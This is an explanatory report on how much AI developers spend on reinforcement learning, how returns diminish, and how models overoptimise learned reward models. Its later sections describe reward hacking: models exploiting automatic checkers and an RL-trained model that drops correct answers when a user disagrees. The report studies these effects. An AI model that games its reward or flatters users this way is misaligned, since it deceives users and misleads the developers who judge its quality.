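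Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss on Kaplan's loss curves but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Something other than better pretraining produced those gains, possibly the training that followed it, but the scores don't show how much Anthropic spent on it.

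In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic had adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on a public capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A late increase in RL spending could explain Anthropic's acceleration, but so could help from AI coding agents. This is an inference from results, so it is weaker evidence of spending than a budget or compute figure would be.

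### Google, Alibaba and Moonshot

Google has not published how much compute it uses for RL on Gemini. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro had used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining by the time the model launched. It believed that Google had raised the amount for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with other large developers. SemiAnalysis did not show how it reached these figures. No estimate for Gemini 4 appears to be public.

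SemiAnalysis put post-training at Alibaba's Qwen team at around 5% of pretraining compute and described most Chinese developers as still early in scaling RL. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot welcomed the "high-compute RL training" that Cursor had done on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. No public RL figure appears to exist for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's October 2026 model.

### Spending on environments

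Developers pay for RL environments as well as compute. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to a newsletter by Barber and Denain for Epoch AI. This is the largest reported sum, and it excludes the chips that would run the training. Later versions that call it a commitment, or an amount already spent, go beyond the original report.

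Single environments cost much less. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website, in which a model can practise clicking and typing, often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Five hundred would cost $10 million. A budget of $1 billion would buy 50,000 at that price, so it must also cover costlier products, such as working imitations of office software, and the experts who design and grade the tasks.

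SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. It believed Anthropic worked with more than a dozen of them, while OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall. Investors expect the market to grow. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old company that builds environments, reached a $750 million valuation.

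Coding tasks can come from existing software, but few candidates pass the checks. SemiAnalysis describes one automated pipeline that started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and the change made all such tests pass without breaking any others. This left 21,336 tasks, or fewer than 5%. Cursor reduces the labour of setting up new environments by having earlier versions of Composer install and verify the software.

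A developer can reuse an environment to train later models, so spending in one year may support several years of RL. The effect on overoptimisation also depends on what the developer buys, because more website copies allow more training, while better tests make the proxy reward more accurate.

### Has RL caught up with pretraining?

Set side by side, the public figures rarely measure the same thing:

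| Model | Date | RL figure | Unit | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 10 times o1 | Not stated | Reading of OpenAI's chart | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10 times Grok 3 | Not stated | Developer's statement, as reported | The Information |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "At pretraining scale" | Not stated, probably GPU-hours | Developer's statement | xAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Post-training under 5% of pretraining | Compute, unspecified | Outside estimate | SemiAnalysis |
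| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Late 2025 | Post-training over 10% of pretraining | "Cost" | Developer's statement | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | Post-training about 5% of pretraining | Compute, unspecified | Outside estimate | SemiAnalysis |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | 20 times Composer 1; post-training above pretraining | Compute, unspecified | Developer's statement | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Continued pretraining and RL 85% of total | Compute, unspecified | Developer's statement | Cursor |
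| Most Claude models of 2026 | December 2026 | Total under 1e26, including RL | FLOP | Developer's statement; inclusion of RL second-hand | IT之家, backslashN |

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would probably catch up with the frontier of training compute by 2026. The forecast assumed that RL compute would keep growing tenfold every three to five months, as it apparently had between o1 and o3, and that the largest RL runs were then about the size of R1's. Once RL compute reached the frontier, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

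Epoch AI based its forecast's starting point on its early estimate for R1, which was roughly a hundred times too high. At the assumed growth rate, starting a hundred times lower delays convergence by six to ten months. But OpenAI's RL runs may have been much larger than DeepSeek's, so the error does not necessarily make the forecast wrong.

The table supports the forecast more strongly when compute is measured in chip time than in FLOP. If the Grok 4 slide compared GPU-hours, xAI's RL run matched a frontier pretraining run in July 2025, earlier than forecast. The same run probably used between 1.5e25 and 6e25 FLOP, which is less than a frontier pretraining run. SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training and RL take more than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute also suggests that budgets are converging, although it covers experiments and discarded models as well as released ones.

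Cursor's figures are weaker evidence about Epoch AI's forecast than their size suggests. Post-training for Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining its base model, but the forecast concerned the largest training runs in the industry, and Cursor wrote that a shortage of compute had kept it from training much further. Anthropic disclosed that RL and pretraining together used less than 1e26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models, which is evidence against convergence at that level for those models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far from parity, but all three date from January 2026 or earlier. Convergence by the end of 2026 is therefore plausible for the heaviest spenders when measured in GPU-hours, but no public figure establishes it in FLOP.

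### Why the costs differ

Reusing another company's model raises the RL share without any extra RL. Cursor did not have to pay to pretrain Kimi K2.5, so it could spend its budget on later stages. A developer can also reuse its own base model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o. If three models share one pretraining run and each receives RL worth 30% of that run, each has an RL share of 30%, but the developer has spent 90% as much on RL as on pretraining.

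The stages after pretraining are becoming expensive, even for those who don't have to pay for pretraining. Lambert compares outside researchers' position in post-training with their position in pretraining at the start of 2023, when the resources required were moving out of reach.

The compute needed for each RL token depends on the size of the model. At 8 FLOP per active parameter, a token takes about 2.6e11 FLOP on Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, and 1.6e12 FLOP on a model with 200 billion. A company training the larger model would therefore use about six times as much compute as one training Kimi K2.5, even if both ran the same number of rollouts of the same length on the same tasks.

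Rollout length varies more. Cursor reports that rollouts for Composer 2.5 can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with the roughly 4,000 that Epoch AI assumed for R1-Zero. Composer's rollouts are longer because the model reads files, runs commands and revises its work over many turns. A 200,000-token rollout on Kimi K2.5 takes about 5e16 FLOP, compared with 1.2e15 for a 4,000-token rollout on DeepSeek-V3. The real gap is somewhat different because long texts require extra arithmetic, while tools supply some tokens that the model would otherwise generate. A rollout of either length may receive only one score, at the end, so forty times as much compute does not give the model forty times as many scores to learn from.

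Developers can influence this length through the reward. For Composer 2, Cursor subtracted a penalty that grew with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and rose fastest on short tasks. DeepSeek included a length penalty for V3.2 but reduced it for an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, to see what longer reasoning would achieve. A weaker penalty increases the compute used for each rollout.

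Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, shifts RL spending to the model that produces the output. DeepSeek found that a model trained on data from its specialist models performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further RL closed the gap. The developer therefore pays for much of the exploration only once, when it trains the specialists. A company can avoid even that expense by training on outputs from another developer's models, as Microsoft and Nvidia did for part of the training of Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron.

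Companies pay different prices for chips, and the chips differ. Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a commercial platform that hosts RL for its customers, and later moved to SpaceXAI's clusters. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity that it leases to Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Owning this capacity does not make the compute free, because SpaceXAI cannot rent out the hours it uses for its own training. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per hour. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia B300s using low-precision numbers, so an hour of its training contains far more FLOP than an hour on DeepSeek's H800s at the same utilisation.

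## What additional reinforcement learning buys

A developer with a fixed compute budget gets the best model by moving compute from pretraining to RL until an additional FLOP would improve the model equally in either stage. The optimal RL share could be 1% or 50%, depending on how quickly returns diminish in each stage. A large share is a sign of excess only if it exceeds the optimum, and a few studies give a rough idea of what that is.

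### How returns fall off within one run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to measure how results improve with RL compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, the model attempted 1,000 problems held out from training, 16 times each, and the researchers recorded the pass rate, or the fraction of attempts that were correct. The pass rate followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

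gain so far ÷ total possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. The total possible gain is A minus the starting pass rate, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B is the steepness of the curve. With a higher B, the model covers the middle of the curve with a smaller increase in compute.

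The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and found that it closely predicted the rest. The ceiling was 64.5%, the midpoint 10,909 GPU-hours and the steepness 1.70. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the curve gives:

(10,909 ÷ 50,000)^1.70 ≈ 0.075

1 ÷ (1 + 0.075) ≈ 0.93

The model had therefore made 93% of its total gain halfway through the run. The same calculation gives the other points on the curve:

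| RL compute in GPU-hours | Part of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 (beyond the actual run) | 99% |

If the pass rate had started at 25%, for example, the total gain would be about 40 percentage points. The first 10,909 GPU-hours would have added 20 points, and the last 50,000 only about two.

The ceiling is specific to one model, training recipe and set of problems. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per rollout instead of 14,000 raised it from 61% to 64.5%, but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by up to about two points,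 so only the larger of these differences are clearly more than noise.

In slides for a 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low performance ceiling. A developer with a poor recipe could use 100,000 GPU-hours and get a worse model than a competitor who used 10,000. High spending may therefore mean that a developer has a recipe worth scaling, or that it is spending heavily to gain the last few points of performance from a poor one.

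Generating more rollouts for each problem runs into a similar limit. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how to divide RL compute between rollouts, problems and training steps. The best number of rollouts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off. On their easier problem set, 512 was best even at the largest budgets, although they tested up to 2,048. They argue that returns must saturate when the base model and the problems stay the same. To keep improving, a developer needs a better base model or new problems, which helps explain the demand for RL environments.

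### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

Khatri and colleagues kept the pretrained model fixed in each comparison, so their curve does not show how much a developer should have spent on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied both stages. It used chess because small models can learn the game with little compute and a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games people played online. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning written as sequences of moves and ran RL on chess puzzles. A rollout scored 1 only if every move matched the known solution.

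The researchers compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best fraction of total compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At 32%, RL used almost half as much compute as pretraining.

They summarised the results in a joint scaling law for pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right:

pass@1 after RL = f + g × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

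The first term, f, is a model's pass@1 after a reference amount of RL compute, which the researchers set at 1e20 FLOP. It depends on the pretraining loss, and models with a lower loss almost always did better after RL. The second term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It was larger for models pretrained on more text and, to a lesser extent, for models with more parameters. More pretraining therefore gives a model a better starting point for RL and a larger gain from additional RL compute.

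The researchers used this law to search through hypothetical budgets and found that the best share for RL was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. If the same shares applied to large language models, the RL shares of R1-Zero and Olmo 3, both below 1% of FLOP, would be far too low.

To test the law outside chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 versions during pretraining and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. As in chess, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those pretrained for longer improved faster. The results support both terms of the law, but the researchers did not test which split between pretraining and RL is best for mathematics.

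The chess percentages would not be a reliable guide for a frontier model. The law treats the middle of the S-curve as a straight line, so it predicts the same gain from every tenfold increase in RL compute, with no ceiling. Near a real ceiling, following it would put too much compute into RL. The largest budget in the search was 1e21 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 1e26 that the largest models use. Chess is also a single task with an exact score, while a general model must perform many tasks that are harder to grade.

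The best split also depends on the unit used to measure compute. The chess study used FLOP, but developers pay for chip time. In Olmo 3's training, the two units differed by a factor of twenty, and at that ratio an RL share of 25% in FLOP would be 500% in GPU-hours. A developer who pays by the hour would probably choose much less RL than the chess results suggest.

Theoretical work also suggests that the best split of compute between training stages varies. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. In this model, pretraining takes the largest share of compute in the best split. The best share for RL rises when the training examples contain errors in their intermediate steps, presumably because imitating those examples becomes less useful. If pretraining stays fixed, however,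 a larger budget for the later stages favours supervised fine-tuning over RL.

Better pretraining methods can also raise the RL share. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announces a reasoning model, reports that new pretraining methods match the capabilities of an earlier Meta model with less than a tenth of the compute. A developer who used such an improvement to cut its pretraining compute by 90% would have ten times the RL share without doing any more RL. The share may also be high because the developer sells agents. Web text contains few complete records of someone operating software over hundreds of steps, so such a developer has good reason to teach this through RL.

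### One attempt or many

RL tends to make a model's first answer more reliable, but it can reduce the range of problems the model can solve given many attempts. Researchers measure this range with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If RL makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, its average pass@1 rises to 50%, but its average pass@16 falls to 50%.

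In the chess study, pass@1 kept rising with more RL, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and in some cases fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL with the same amount of compute. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The reward was exact, so faulty scoring did not cause these mistakes.

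The effect of RL on pass@k varies with the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran RL on two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, mainly using mathematics problems. RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, which the larger model had rarely solved, that model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

The researchers attribute both outcomes to changes in how often the model chooses each strategy. If RL makes a rare but correct strategy more common, the model can solve more problems within a given number of attempts. If RL suppresses the only strategy that works on a problem, the model may stop solving it. In samples of equal size, the number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not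 tried in 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have used some of those strategies with more attempts.

Meta reports a more favourable result for Muse Spark. Pass@1 and pass@16 rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning. However, Meta measured pass@16 on the training problems and reported only accuracy on new ones. A large run therefore need not lower pass@16, but a decline might appear only with hundreds of attempts per problem.

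Higher pass@1 may be worth some loss of pass@k in a product that shows users one answer. The loss matters more if the developer plans further RL, because RL can strengthen only solutions the model still produces.

### Ord's comparison with inference compute

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that RL is a much more expensive way to improve a model than letting it think for longer. He estimates in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL compute must increase about 10,000-fold to match the benefit of a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

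He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME against RL compute and against the compute used to answer (inference compute). Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

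OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold. Ord also compares the finished models and finds that o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. This fits his rule that ten times as much RL improves accuracy about as much as three times as much inference.

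The factor of 10,000 is a round number. The o1 chart shows a gain of about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, so a gain of 60 points would take about 4,000 times as much compute. The o3 chart shows about 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which implies roughly 7,000 times as much. Because the slope determines an exponent, small errors in reading a chart can change the result greatly.

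Ord's prediction about cost depends on RL having started from a very small base. If RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Each further tenfold increase in RL then multiplies the total by almost ten. Ord thought that xAI's RL compute had caught up with pretraining with Grok 4 and that the other leading developers were close. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from another tenfold increase in RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

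His companion essay for Oxford AIGI, a university group that studies AI governance, offers a possible cause. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, but at most 1 bit from an entire rollout in RL with a pass-or-fail score. For a 10,000-token rollout, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. The essay notes that these are upper limits and that some bits are worth much more than others. For example, learning whether a proof is correct may be more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page.

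A low yield of information does not by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit, the curve would shift right on a logarithmic axis but stay equally steep. The slope would fall if the yield dropped during training, which happens when rollouts get longer. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope if accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps.

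### How the prediction has fared

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but doubts the factor of 10,000, because he read the slopes from a few points on a chart without numbers on its compute axis. The revised version of Ord's paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms that each covers a hundredfold increase. This addresses the missing numbers, but the small number of points remains a weakness.

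A stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though at much smaller scales than those of o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training bill. Ord's figure may therefore describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025 better than those of later models.

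Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, extra inference is often cheaper than extra RL. But RL also lets models solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, so its full value can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference. High inference costs also don't last, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months.

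Ord was right that RL would stop being cheap. If SemiAnalysis's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic is accurate, RL was no longer a small addition to their training costs by late 2026.

His stronger claim, that RL had become "too expensive to go much further", has held up less well. Developers accepted the higher cost, as Cursor did with Composer 1.5. When Meta announced Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026, it said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and used more varied environments (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Meta did not say how much of that compute went to RL.

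Ord had already softened his forecast by November 2025, when the revised paper allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL. No leading developer has published enough to show how much of that hundredfold increase it has used. Meta's steady gains still fit his view that returns diminish. The gains grow with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, so each equal improvement takes several times as many steps as the one before.

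### Diminishing returns and overoptimisation

Under diminishing returns, the true result still improves but each improvement takes more compute, whereas under overoptimisation the training score keeps rising while the true result gets worse. Suppose a developer doubles RL compute on coding problems and the share of programs that pass the unit tests rises from 62% to 64%. If the share that work correctly rises from 58% to 59%, the extra training took a lot of compute but improved the model. If that share falls from 58% to 55%, the developer would have had a better model by stopping earlier.

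The amount spent and the training score are the same in both cases, and testing on new problems does not always reveal the difference. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems but scored them with the same kind of automatic check used in training. A model that had learned to exploit the checker could do so on those problems too, and the curve would look just as smooth. This is unlikely to explain their results, because a check that matches the final answer to a mathematics problem is hard to exploit, and the model's AIME scores also rose. It would be a more serious concern where unit tests or a grading model supplied the score.

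In some of their smaller-batch runs, scores on other benchmarks did stop rising while performance on the held-out problems kept improving. This is a warning sign, though the other scores did not fall. In another run, using DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, performance got worse after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit. The pass rate that the training was meant to raise also fell, so the problem was unstable training rather than overoptimisation.

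Whether a result counts as overoptimisation can also depend on how the developer intends to use the model. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes RL on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per rollout. Training on one set of problems raised accuracy by 41.3 percentage points at that limit but lowered it by 22.3 points when the model could use 64,000 tokens. That is a success for a product that gives short answers, but a failure for a developer who wants the model to solve harder problems by thinking longer. The loss came from problems so hard that many rollouts ran out of tokens, which taught the model to treat the limit as fixed. Training on easier problems with the same limit preserved the model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

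## Overoptimisation of a learned reward model

Under the strict definition in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), overoptimisation begins when further training keeps raising the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, meaning quality by the standard the developer cares about. It does not include cases where the true reward only levels off.

Overoptimisation differs from overfitting to training examples. An overfitted model scores well on its training prompts and worse on new ones, so a developer can detect overfitting by using the same reward model to score responses to new prompts. An overoptimised model can score well on both, so detecting overoptimisation requires a better judge than the reward model.

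The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats overoptimisation and reward hacking as closely related names for one weakness. However, reward hacking can occur without overoptimisation, because a model can earn part of its reward by an unintended route while its average true quality is still rising.

A reward can also be wrong from the start. If it scores long answers higher when users want short ones, quality may fall from the first step. Overoptimisation requires a reward that starts as a useful guide to quality and becomes a bad one as the model changes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model gives them with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant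 feature. Suppose only the third answer has this feature, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The worst answer has the highest reward, but it is so rare that the reward still looks like a good guide to the starting model's answers.

Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by e^(strength × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The strength is the inverse of the KL penalty's coefficient:

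| Optimisation strength | Chance of best answer | Chance of worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 78% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 75% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 31% | 69% | 0.61 | 0.55 |

At first the model mostly shifts from the mediocre answer to the best one. Later it shifts from the best answer to the worst, and the average reward rises throughout.

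A flawed reward does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising against it does no harm.

### The gold reward model experiment

Quantitative study of this curve began with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality throughout many training runs would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so the researchers, all at OpenAI, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and defined its score as the true reward.

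The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had used for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

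They optimised using RL with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but it changes which answers are produced, so it also has a KL distance from the original model. That distance is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

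### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues described the average gold score with two formulas. In both, d is the square root of the KL distance between the original and the optimised model, and the score starts at zero:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

RL: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gain, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The logarithm is natural, so KL distance is measured in nats.

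With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3 for RL, the slope of the curve, α − β log d − β, reaches zero when log d = (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.33, or d ≈ 10.3. The true reward peaks there at 10.3 × (1 − 0.3 × 2.33) ≈ 3.1. It returns to zero when log d = 1 ÷ 0.3, or d ≈ 28.

| d | KL distance in nats | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

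The curve is fairly flat around its peak. Going from d = 5 to the peak quadruples the KL distance but adds only 0.5 to the true reward, so a developer who stops somewhat early loses little true reward.

The formulas predicted results well beyond the data used to choose them. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The RL formula fails very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

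Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average are then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality, so the noise halves the benefit but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

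### What moved the peak

A larger proxy reward model made overoptimisation start later. In the RL runs, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, but β fell smoothly. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0.

More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the results, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved them substantially.

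The size of the language model affected overoptimisation less than the researchers had expected. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence of a general rule.

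The KL penalty, which many developers use to prevent overoptimisation, did not change the gold score a model reached at a given KL distance. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so the researchers left it out of their other runs. They warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

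Later experiments found broadly similar results. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how often RL made Llama-3.1-8B give up a correct answer when a user disagreed. A KL penalty cut the rate from 67.6% to 53.8% but also lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points. The overall result hardly changed. A GPT-4o judge preferred the RL-trained model to the model before RL 62.3% of the time without the penalty and 62.8% with it.

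### KL distance and compute

The horizontal axis of these curves is KL distance, not compute or money. Within one run, KL distance and compute are related. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the true reward in a run like the one in the example peaked after 1,000 steps, it would be back to zero after about 2,700. No such conversion works across runs with different settings.

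The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Two runs can generate the same number of rollouts and use the same amount of compute, yet the one with the higher learning rate will usually move further from the starting model. A KL penalty keeps the model closer to the starting model, so a run with a strong penalty can reach a certain distance and then keep using compute without moving much further.

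A larger model uses more compute per token but doesn't necessarily move further from its initial policy. Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model used about five times as many FLOP per token as their smaller one, but its KL distance from the initial policy was shorter after the same number of steps.

The number of distinct tasks probably matters too, although the experiment did not test it. A developer can run a million rollouts as 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, or as ten attempts at each of 100,000 tasks. Both use the same FLOP if the rollouts are equally long, but with fewer tasks, training has many more chances to reinforce whatever the reward model overrates on each one.

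Some RL compute goes to grading the model's outputs rather than training it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used language models as graders and had them reason before giving a score. Training ran on 32 A100 chips for 120 hours and the graders ran on another 32, so each used 3,840 GPU-hours. A grader that needed less compute would have cut the total by up to half, but it could easily have made overoptimisation worse.

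Conversely, a run that uses very little compute can overoptimise severely. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a model with only 410 million parameters. Beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats, its gold score fell below zero, meaning it was worse than before RL.

KL distance is an imperfect measure of optimisation pressure. RL reached the same proxy score as best-of-n at a far greater KL distance. Rewording that leaves every score the same still adds to the distance, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. In the discussion under a LessWrong post about the work, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the researchers say they chose KL mostly because earlier studies had used it.

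A KL distance that is safe for one reward may be far too large for another. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a hand-designed reward. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL distance rose from about 0.001 to 0.007. If the log gives an average per token, as is common in GRPO training, the distance at step 45 was only about 2 nats for a 300-token answer. The accuracy figures are noisy with so few questions, but by the end of training accuracy on a larger set of 320 had fallen by 43 percentage points.

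### Replacing the reward model during training

A developer can stop training before the peak, collect new judgements of the model's current answers and train a new reward model on them. Those answers are then no longer unfamiliar to the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if each of k reward models covers an equal part of the distance:

true reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

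In the earlier example, the true reward is back to zero at d = 28 with one reward model. With four, the formula gives a true reward of 0.3 × 28 × log 4 ≈ 11.6 at the same distance. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers had not tested either assumption over several rounds.

Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment and found a benefit, though a smaller one. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 70 million or 160 million, and collected new preferences in each of four rounds. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large KL distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method.

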